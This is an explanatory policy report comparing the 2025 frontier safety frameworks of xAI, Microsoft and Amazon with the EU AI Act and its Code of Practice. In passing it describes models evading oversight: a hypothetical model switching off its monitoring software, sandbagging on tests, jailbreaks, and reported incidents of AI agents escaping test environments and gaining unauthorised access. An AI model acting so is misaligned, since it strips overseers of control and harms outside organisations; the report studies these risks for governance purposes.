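# The 2025 safety frameworks of xAI, Microsoft and Amazon measured against the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter

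## What were the Seoul frameworks, and what did the EU Code add?

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company explains which severe dangers its most capable models might create, how it tests for them, and what it will do if a test finds one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first such policy that September. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. In July 2025 the European Union issued a Code of Practice, which is far more detailed than the Seoul promise and describes how providers of the most capable models can satisfy the EU's AI Act. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made the Seoul promise, published frameworks in 2025, and signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

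### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The other thirteen were Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Others joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes additions to the list in its last update, of 7 February 2025.

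The text is short. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first five concern risk:

- Under paragraph I, a company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Under II, it sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples of intolerable situations.
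- Under III, it describes how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model).
- Under IV, it lays out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back down, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- Under V, it keeps investing in its ability to do all this.

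In paragraph VI, companies also promise to set up internal governance with assigned roles, responsibilities and enough resources. In paragraphs VII and VIII, they promise to publish how they carry out the other commitments, share information too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as their home government, and explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks.

The Seoul text leaves much to each company and has no list of risks that everyone must cover. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as someone could check whether a model has crossed them. No authority receives the framework, and a company faces no penalty for a weak one.

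The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that developers without a framework would publish one before the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Because of that deadline, several frameworks appeared that month. Microsoft's change log dates its first version 8 February, with the day still in square brackets. Amazon also published in February, and xAI released a draft dated 10 February. METR's list later grew to twelve developers, including these three.

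### The three documents

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) runs to 14 pages and traces its origin to Seoul. It aims to manage risks to national security and large-scale public safety that could emerge as models grow more capable. Microsoft tracks three capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberoperations, and "advanced autonomy", meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. It screens its most advanced models with general benchmarks (one trigger for screening is training compute above 10^26 operations) and examines more closely any model that shows frontier capabilities. Microsoft then rates each tracked capability low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical rating means further review and safeguards before deployment. Microsoft leaves longer-term or more speculative capabilities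 to research, and it handles risks that depend heavily on culture or use through its wider AI governance programme.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has five pages of main text and an appendix on the company's existing security practices. Amazon describes it as consistent with the Seoul commitments and thanks METR for feedback. Amazon's central promise is not to deploy a frontier model that exceeds specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The framework sets a single "Critical Capability Threshold" for each of three risks, which are CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research and development, whereas Microsoft uses a four-step scale.

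xAI's nine-page Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) divides risks differently, into malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use covers CBRN weapons and major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Loss of control covers scenarios in which an AI system escapes its developers' direction, for which xAI mostly measures tendencies such as deception and flattery. xAI is the only one of the three companies to give loss of control its own heading, and the only one to set numerical limits for deployment. It also uses the word "may" more freely than the other two, outlining thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

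That August text replaced the Paris draft, in which xAI (2025) covered only future models not yet in development and promised an update within three months. The update took more than six months, so xAI's framework came out six weeks after the final Code. Microsoft and Amazon wrote theirs five months before the final Code, when only drafts were in circulation. Yet xAI's nine pages do not mention the Code or the AI Act.

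All three companies promised to revise their frameworks, and two have since issued new versions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February 2026. xAI (2025) issued a renamed Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with a Californian transparency law, and a further version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. The later versions can show whether a company closed a gap, but they are not evidence of what it had promised in 2025.

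### Article 55 and the compute threshold

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is binding law. Part of it concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Article 53 gives every provider of such a model some duties of documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that can spread across the EU market. Those providers must:

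- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

The Act uses training compute as a proxy for systemic risk, so a model can be classified before anyone examines it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are individual sums and multiplications. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

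A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

It is partly guesswork which of the three companies' models Article 55 covers, since developers often don't disclose training compute. The experts who chaired the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as one example of a covered model, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. xAI is the clearest case of the three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, used more than 10^26 operations, over ten times the threshold, and xAI released the more capable Grok 4 in July. Amazon's most likely candidate from that year is Nova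 Premier, then its largest Nova model, and Microsoft's is MAI-1-preview, which entered public testing in August. Both are inferences from the models' standing in each company's range, not from published compute totals. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI bears the provider's duties for those.

### What the Code contains

Article 55 is less than a page long and gives companies little help in deciding how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, fills that gap. The official copy is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is for the small number whose models carry systemic risk. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns safety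 frameworks, so "the Code" below means that chapter alone.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has ten Commitments, each carried out through numbered steps called Measures. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Commitment | What a signatory undertakes | Nearest Seoul promise |
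|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, apply and update a state-of-the-art framework, and give it to the AI Office | Publish a framework |
| 2. Risk identification | Find the model's systemic risks by a structured process and write scenarios for them | Paragraph I |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate each risk, and keep watching after release | Paragraph I |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Fix criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model satisfies them | Paragraphs II and IV |
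| 5. Safety mitigations | Apply safeguards robust enough to withstand attack | Paragraph III |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access | Paragraph III |
| 7. Model Reports | Report each model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, and keep the report current | Paragraph VII, in part |
| 8. Responsibility | Assign roles and resources, and promote a healthy risk culture | Paragraph VI |
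| 9. Serious incidents | Track serious incidents and report them within fixed periods | None |
| 10. Documentation and transparency | Keep records, and publish summaries where the risks make that necessary | Paragraph VII, in part |

The two texts differ more than the right-hand column suggests. Paragraph I of the Seoul text lets a company choose which risks to study, while Commitment 2 of the Code requires it to look for systemic risks itself and also assess four specified ones: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Seoul text has nothing on reporting incidents to an authority. Its signatories promised only to encourage outsiders to find and report faults.

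Even where Seoul and the Code overlap, the Code is much more exact about what a framework must contain. A company must state at which points in a model's life it will run extra, lighter tests, and why. It must describe and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, and outline the safeguards that each level of risk would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. Finally, it must explain how responsibility is divided, how governments and other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead, if they do, and how the framework will be updated.

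The biggest change is probably that the Code requires companies to report to a regulator, whereas Seoul frameworks are addressed to the public. A signatory of the Code must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Model Report then applies the framework to a particular model, covering what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Seoul commitments did not oblige companies to make that case to a regulator for each model.

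The chapter also allows some flexibility. Its duties scale with the risk, smaller companies get simpler terms, and many Measures depend on what is "appropriate". Signatories may use other methods if they can show that these work at least as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere.

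### What signing does

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have the same four duties under Article 55 either way. A provider that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose, and the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty in return. Under the chapter's objectives, however, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

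The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have therefore all accepted the same ten Commitments on safety and security. Of the sixteen original Seoul companies, eight signed the whole Code, xAI signed this chapter, and the other seven, including Meta, are not on the list. Signing does not mean that a company has a model covered by Article 55, since the signatories include several small firms far from the frontier.

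### The dates, and enforcement so far

The duties under Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* also indicates. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is one of these models.

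None of these dates has moved. The EU did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as systems built into regulated products, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. While the proposal was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose maker built the underlying model too.

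Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) lists the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). A false or incomplete answer to a request for information is enough for a fine. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules of procedure for using these powers (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026).

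The AI Office has a small staff for the job. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 people, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts provides outside help, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from firms that build on other companies' models.

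The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after it gained the power to do so, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions on Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly firms not yet in informal contact with the Office. The published accounts do not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether xAI, Microsoft or Amazon was among them.

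Since then public attention has shifted to OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could recall a model in extreme cases. In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and an objection from lawyers, who argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. The question is unsettled, and it matters for the Code because signatories promise to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, some of those promises may go further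 than the Act can require.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The same issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), describes an open letter in which civil-society groups and researchers urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Judging by the letter, enforcement had not gone much beyond information requests by late November.

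### How to judge a framework against the Code

This report gives each duty one of three verdicts. A duty is **met** if the company describes a process that would satisfy the Measure if carried out as written. It is **partly met** if the company addresses only part of the duty, or uses wording that lets the company do nothing, as xAI often does by writing "may". It is **not met in the text** if the framework contains no such process.

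All three verdicts concern documents, and a company may follow a practice that it has not written about. The Code requires a full framework for the AI Office but at most a summary for the public, so Microsoft, Amazon and xAI may each have given the Office a longer text than the one on their websites. A written promise does not prove a practice either, and the November letter complained that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. "Not met in the text" is not an accusation of breach, especially for Microsoft and Amazon, which published their frameworks before the final Code existed.

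Measure 1.3, on updates, requires a signatory to assess its framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. The assessment covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. Every update needs a changelog with reasons, a version number and a date.

Microsoft promises to discuss possible improvements every six months, and Amazon promises to revisit its framework at least annually. Both reviews are frequent enough, but neither company ties them to a check on its own past departures from the rules, so both only partly meet the duty of assessment. xAI also partly meets it, because it mentions regular reviews of adherence but gives no interval. Microsoft included a changelog from the start, with a version number on every page, although a first version had no changes to explain.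 xAI does not meet the changelog requirement in its text, because the August framework that replaced its February draft has a date at the top but no list of changes.

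## Did the frameworks cover the risks that the Code requires?

In 2025 all three companies tracked the risk of their models helping with weapons and cyberattacks, as the Code requires, although xAI left out radiological and nuclear weapons. Their coverage of loss of control was uneven, and none of them treated harmful manipulation as a separate risk. Commitment 2 also requires companies to search for other systemic risks. Microsoft outlined such a search, Amazon hinted at one, and xAI described none.

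### How a signatory arrives at its list of risks

The legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the four specified systemic risks a "mandatory floor", to which a company adds whatever its own search turns up. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the work in this order:

1. The company lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It considers five types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It uses general research, what it knows about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office and other official bodies.
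2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, and adds the four specified risks whatever the analysis shows.
4. It writes scenarios for every risk that remains, describing how the harm might come about.

The list in step 1 starts out very long. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, discrimination, harm to animals, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. A signatory has to draw on these examples, but it does not have to conclude that each one is systemic.

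In Step 2, the company checks whether each risk meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, above all whether the risk is specific to the most capable models. The case that a risk is systemic is stronger if, for example, the harm happens fast or is hard to reverse. As sources of risk, the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 features of a model's setup or surroundings, such as its access to tools and its number of users.

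Biased advice about job applicants shows how the filter works. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so it belongs on the first list. But much weaker models give biased advice too, so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It would be harder to argue this about an agent that could run recruitment for thousands of firms with little supervision.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On their reading, a company would still have to search for other risks, but even a wide search might leave it with few beyond the four.

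### The four specified risks in the three documents

The table shows whether the first version of Microsoft's framework, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) identified each of the four risks. It does not cover how well the companies tested for those risks or guarded against them.

| Specified systemic risk | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
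|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | **Met.** Tracks help with all four kinds of weapon | **Met.** Tracks help with all four kinds of weapon | **Partly met.** Detailed on biological and chemical weapons, but sets radiological and nuclear ones aside |
| Cyber offence | **Met.** Tracks help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | **Met.** Tracks help with finding and exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities | **Met.** Covers major attacks on critical infrastructure |
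| Loss of control | **Partly met.** Tracks advanced autonomy | **Partly met.** Tracks automated AI research and development | **Met.** Gives the risk its own heading |
| Harmful manipulation | **Not met in the text** | **Not met in the text** | **Not met in the text.** Measures lying and flattery only |

The CBRN row does not show one small gap. All three companies wrote about people who want to build or use weapons, whereas the Code's definition also includes accidents. The omission probably matters little for testing, because a test of whether a model can help someone produce a pathogen would reveal much of the knowledge relevant to both deliberate misuse and accidents. A signatory would still need to consider accidents when it writes its scenarios.

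All three frameworks only partly meet the duty on scenarios. xAI did the most, but only for biological and chemical weapons. With outside experts, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, it identified five steps where an attacker might need help: planning, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out laboratory methods. It was still looking for similar steps in cyberattacks, and it called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Microsoft referred to threat models for its tracked capabilities but did not describe them. Each of Amazon's thresholds only outlines a scenario, such as a non-expert using a model's step-by-step teaching to make and deploy a CBRN weapon.

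This difference helps to explain an odd-looking result from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 22 per cent for risk identification, Amazon 11 per cent and Microsoft 7 per cent. The paper's criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they reward published threat scenarios as well as the choice of risks. The paper called xAI's five steps the leading practice in the industry.

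### Does tracking autonomy cover loss of control?

The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also lists autonomous operation and automated AI research as capabilities that might lead to this risk, so Microsoft and Amazon were each tracking a possible cause of loss of control.

Microsoft's 2025 scale for advanced autonomy rated what a model could do on its own, but not its tendency to evade oversight, which the Code also requires companies to consider. Suppose one model can complete several days of varied office work, correcting its own mistakes, and stops whenever someone tells it to. Another manages only basic half-hour tasks but switches off the software that monitors it. Microsoft's scale would rate the first model high for advanced autonomy and the second low.

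Microsoft's choice is defensible. Low autonomy is reassuring because a model that cannot act for long on its own is unlikely to escape anyone's control, and autonomy is easier to measure than a hidden tendency. But a company with a highly autonomous model loses that reassurance just when it most needs to know whether the model would accept correction. Microsoft seems to have accepted this distinction, because in 2026 it kept advanced autonomy on its list and added loss of control as a separate item.

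Amazon's framework was a weaker match for the Code's loss-of-control risk. It tracked automated AI research because this could speed up the development of models that pose greater CBRN, cyber or other severe risks. It also defined critical capabilities as ones that could do significant harm "if misused", but in a loss of control the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A company could therefore follow the framework exactly without ever checking whether a model would resist being shut down.

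xAI named the right risk and looked at behaviour as well as ability. It noted that a model might develop values at odds with human interests, and that many escape scenarios depend on hacking skills, which it already tracked under malicious use. That is enough to identify the risk, though the Code would also require the scenarios that xAI found so hard to specify.

### Do tests for lying and flattery cover manipulation?

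The Code defines harmful manipulation as enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The methods include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual. The Code particularly emphasises long conversations and cases where people cannot tell they are being influenced.

Two of xAI's tests measure something close to this. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The other test measures sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, in ordinary conversation. xAI used both as evidence about loss of control, reasoning that a deceptive or flattering model is harder to supervise.

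Neither test measures whether a model can change what people believe or do. A political campaign might ask a model for 50,000 personalized messages to discourage particular groups from voting, all of them accurate but selective. A model could write them without lying or flattering its user, and so do well on both tests while engaging in the kind of manipulation the Code covers. Testing for manipulation would mean measuring how persuasive the model is and whether it agrees to such requests.

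xAI also instructed its models not to mislead users and said it was exploring tools to help people sort through biased material. Those steps may reduce some manipulation, but xAI did not present manipulation as a risk to assess, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

The omission also affects fundamental rights. Manipulation is the only one of the four specified risks whose definition mentions fundamental rights and democratic processes, including the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. A company that leaves it out must rely on its wider search for risks to find any that are expressly about rights.

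### How xAI set radiological and nuclear risk aside

xAI spent more than a page on biological and chemical weapons, and two sentences on radiological and nuclear ones. Its assessments to date, it wrote, showed that its models did not substantially increase the likelihood of malicious use and generally posed an acceptable risk. It gave two reasons. International and American controls on nuclear secrets made it "reasonably confident" that its models had not trained on sensitive non-public information. And strict controls on nuclear material meant that nobody could act on anything relevant the models might produce.

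The conclusion may well be right. Under the Code, though, CBRN is a specified risk with four named parts, so xAI could not drop two of them at the identification stage. It would have to take them through the whole analysis:

- **Scenarios.** xAI would describe how a model might help, and treat the two kinds of weapon separately. Its argument about material is stronger for nuclear bombs than for radiological devices, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day.
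- **Background information.** The Code suggests reviewing training data, among other methods. xAI inferred what was in its data from the existence of government controls, and did not mention a review.
- **Testing.** xAI named four benchmarks for malicious use. They cover biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and none includes nuclear or radiological questions. The Code recognises that some of the relevant knowledge is secret and offers "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as a way to test for it.
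- **An estimate.** xAI would estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. Words would do, for example "unlikely" and "high impact". "Generally pose an acceptable risk" gives neither.

It could decide whether the risk was acceptable only then. The work need not be large, because scrutiny under the Code should be in proportion to the risk. A company may use less than state-of-the-art methods, but only where these are enough to rule the risk out "conclusively", which is a higher standard than reasonable confidence. xAI may have held much of the evidence already, since it referred to assessments it had done, but it did not describe those assessments.

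Other companies have also left these weapons out. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere, a Canadian developer, explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks because it considered the research on them immature. One of the Code's recitals, by contrast, invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are missing or poor.

### The search for other risks

In 2025 Microsoft wrote that it was studying a range of possible capability-related risks, assessing their severity and likelihood, and putting the highest-priority ones into its framework. It took advice from inside and outside the company and promised to revisit the list frequently. This process **partly meets** Measure 2.1, but Microsoft did not say where it looked for new risks, and it considered only threats to national security and large-scale public safety, which leaves out much of what the Code's five types of risk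 cover.

Amazon also **partly meets** the duty, but only just. It promised to work with governments, experts and other companies so that its thresholds accounted for "potentially new" threats, and it expected its testers to notice emerging capabilities early. It did not explain how it would assess a candidate threat or decide whether to add it.

The search requirement is **not met in the text** of xAI's August framework. The section headed "Operational and Societal Risks" covers publishing information, outside review, information security and staff responsibilities, but names no societal risk. xAI monitored public use of its model, Grok, on the social network X and said this helped it identify risks. Such monitoring might reveal unexpected risks, but xAI described it as a way to catch the kinds of risk already in its framework.

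None of the three listed risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, which was typical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on CBRN, cyber capabilities and autonomy, and only a minority address risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied did not explain why they had left risks out, and that none committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk.

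Microsoft said that its general AI governance programme handled harms outside its framework. Under the framework, it also told customers about remaining problems, such as bias, that they would probably need to evaluate further. Amazon similarly had a responsible-AI programme, which covered eight areas.

The Code allows a company to handle harms that are not systemic outside its framework. It has no rule about which department must deal with a risk, and a company may prefer to leave everyday bias to people who already work on it. But the company must first list the harm and check it against the definition of systemic risk. A systemic harm needs the same analysis, acceptance criteria and safeguards as a cyber risk, and the framework must describe them. The company must also explain to the AI Office, in the Model Report, how it searched for risks. Microsoft's 2025 framework left harms to be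 handled elsewhere if they did not threaten national security or public safety, so a systemic risk to fundamental rights could have been excluded without anyone checking whether it was systemic.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, shows what the missing text could look like. Its imaginary developer always selects the four specified risks. It selects others according to whether they stem from advanced capabilities, how far the harm could spread, and how the model is likely to behave in use. Its model cards record which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. Microsoft could have added similar text to its framework in about a page, though the analysis behind it would take much longer.

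### How long should the list be?

Microsoft said it tracked only three capabilities because it wanted to leave speculative dangers to research and focus its heaviest tests on its most capable models. It also argued that many other harms depend on how a customer uses a model and on local laws and norms, so testing the model alone provides little information about them.

These reasons are sensible for a company with limited staff and new testing methods. But when nobody knows how to measure a risk, a framework can end up stating only good intentions about it, as Microsoft's 2026 revision shows.

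The argument about context is weaker for manipulation than for, say, offensive language. What counts as offensive varies by country, but the ability to persuade people, and to do it cheaply for millions at once, is largely a property of the model. The Code also accounts for context by treating the number of users, the tools a model can reach and the vulnerability of a social environment as sources of risk. Under the Code, companies should also consider foreseeable uses when they assess the model.

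Letting each company choose is also a problem because companies will tend to pick risks they already know how to test, and nobody will develop tests for the rest. A fixed minimum list of risks prevents that and lets a regulator compare companies. It matters most for harms that are hard to reverse, because a company cannot wait for a disaster to learn that its list was too short.

On balance, the arguments favour the Code's four compulsory risks. The case for the open-ended search depends more on how the AI Office applies it. The search would catch new dangers with modest effort if it had the strict filter that the chairs want, but otherwise companies could spend a lot of time documenting harms that other laws already cover.

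### What changed after the Code

In February 2026, Microsoft closed most of the gap in its written framework. In the change log, it describes a one-year update following the final Code and two American state laws, and lists the addition of harmful manipulation and loss of control first. The new definitions follow the Code closely. For instance, Microsoft defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

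Microsoft also added sources that its first search had lacked, including open-ended adversarial testing, research, horizon scanning, talks with experts, literature reviews and incident monitoring. It now builds scenarios for each tracked risk, with their severity and likelihood. Risks that do not threaten national security or large-scale public safety still go to the general programme, so the weakness on fundamental rights remains. In the appendix, Microsoft does not set levels for either of the new risks, as it does for weapons and cyberattacks. It says only that it is researching how to evaluate these risks and what to accept.

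xAI's revision borrows even more from the Code. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June 2026, names all four specified risks and cites the Code as the source of its terms. It mentions the five types of harm, fundamental rights included, and repeats the steps of Measure 2.1 almost word for word. The paragraph dismissing radiological and nuclear weapons has gone, and xAI says that it has developed scenarios for the most significant risks. Manipulation again gets the least attention. CBRN, loss of control and cyber offence each have a subsection explaining what xAI does about them, and manipulation has only a definition and a place on the list.

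Amazon had not added manipulation by the autumn of 2025. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which is dated 31 October and postdates the Code, still named three "critical risk domains": CBRN, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon had signed the Code, so signing did not by itself bring a company's public framework into line with it. Meta did not sign, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also leaves out manipulation. It covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

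## Was their model testing as demanding as the Code's?

Microsoft promised the testing closest to the Code's standard, but limited its thorough tests to models that went beyond the existing frontier. Amazon promised the right kinds of test but said little about how it would run them. xAI relied mainly on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. None of the three promised to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk, as the Code requires.

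### What the Code counts as an adequate test

Commitment 3 covers the analysis of every risk that a company has identified. Samwald and colleagues divide the work into five parts:

- **Background information.** The company gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model, for example from research literature, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews.
- **Model evaluations.** It tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Some of this testing has to be open-ended, to reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for.
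- **Risk modelling.** It works out the pathways by which the model could lead to harm, starting from its scenarios.
- **Risk estimation.** It estimates how probable and how severe the harm would be.
- **Monitoring after release.** It keeps collecting evidence while people use the model.

The Code requires evaluations to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A company therefore can't justify a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

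Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for the full assessment before release. A test needs internal validity, meaning that its result is accurate for the test setting. For example, it needs enough questions, and none of them can have leaked into the training data. It also needs external validity, meaning that the result is a fair guide to the model's behavior outside that setting. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the result.

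The company also has to elicit the model's full abilities. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may score zero on a chemistry test even if it can answer the questions, and an attacker who gets past the refusals could obtain those answers. Under the Code, testers must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the company's scenarios and give the model the tools it is likely to have in real products. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

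Companies need to test their safeguards separately, including against attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and fine-tuning (further training that can remove those refusals). The more a company's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test it.

Finally, the Code requires testing teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, for example from a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. They also need enough computing power, engineering help and time, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods.

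The table applies these duties to the 2025 frameworks.

| Duty | Microsoft, February 2025 | Amazon, February 2025 | xAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests at trigger points | Partly met | Partly met | Not met in the text |
| Background information | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Rigorous evaluations before release | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Elicitation | **Met** | Partly met | Not met in the text |
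| Tests of safeguards under attack | Partly met | **Met** | Partly met |
| Qualified teams with enough time | Partly met | Partly met | Not met in the text |
| Risk modelling | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Partly met | Not met in the text | Not met in the text |
| Monitoring after release | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

### Microsoft's screening and deeper tests

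Microsoft planned to screen its advanced models with benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. It chose benchmarks on which the best models typically scored below 70 per cent, with enough prompts to allow for random variation in the answers. It would screen the models during pre-training (the first main stage of training), after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months.

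Microsoft's testing closely resembles the Code's lighter tests, which need not satisfy Appendix 3. Signatories run these tests throughout a model's life at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute or stage of development. Microsoft's stages and six-month interval would work well as trigger points.

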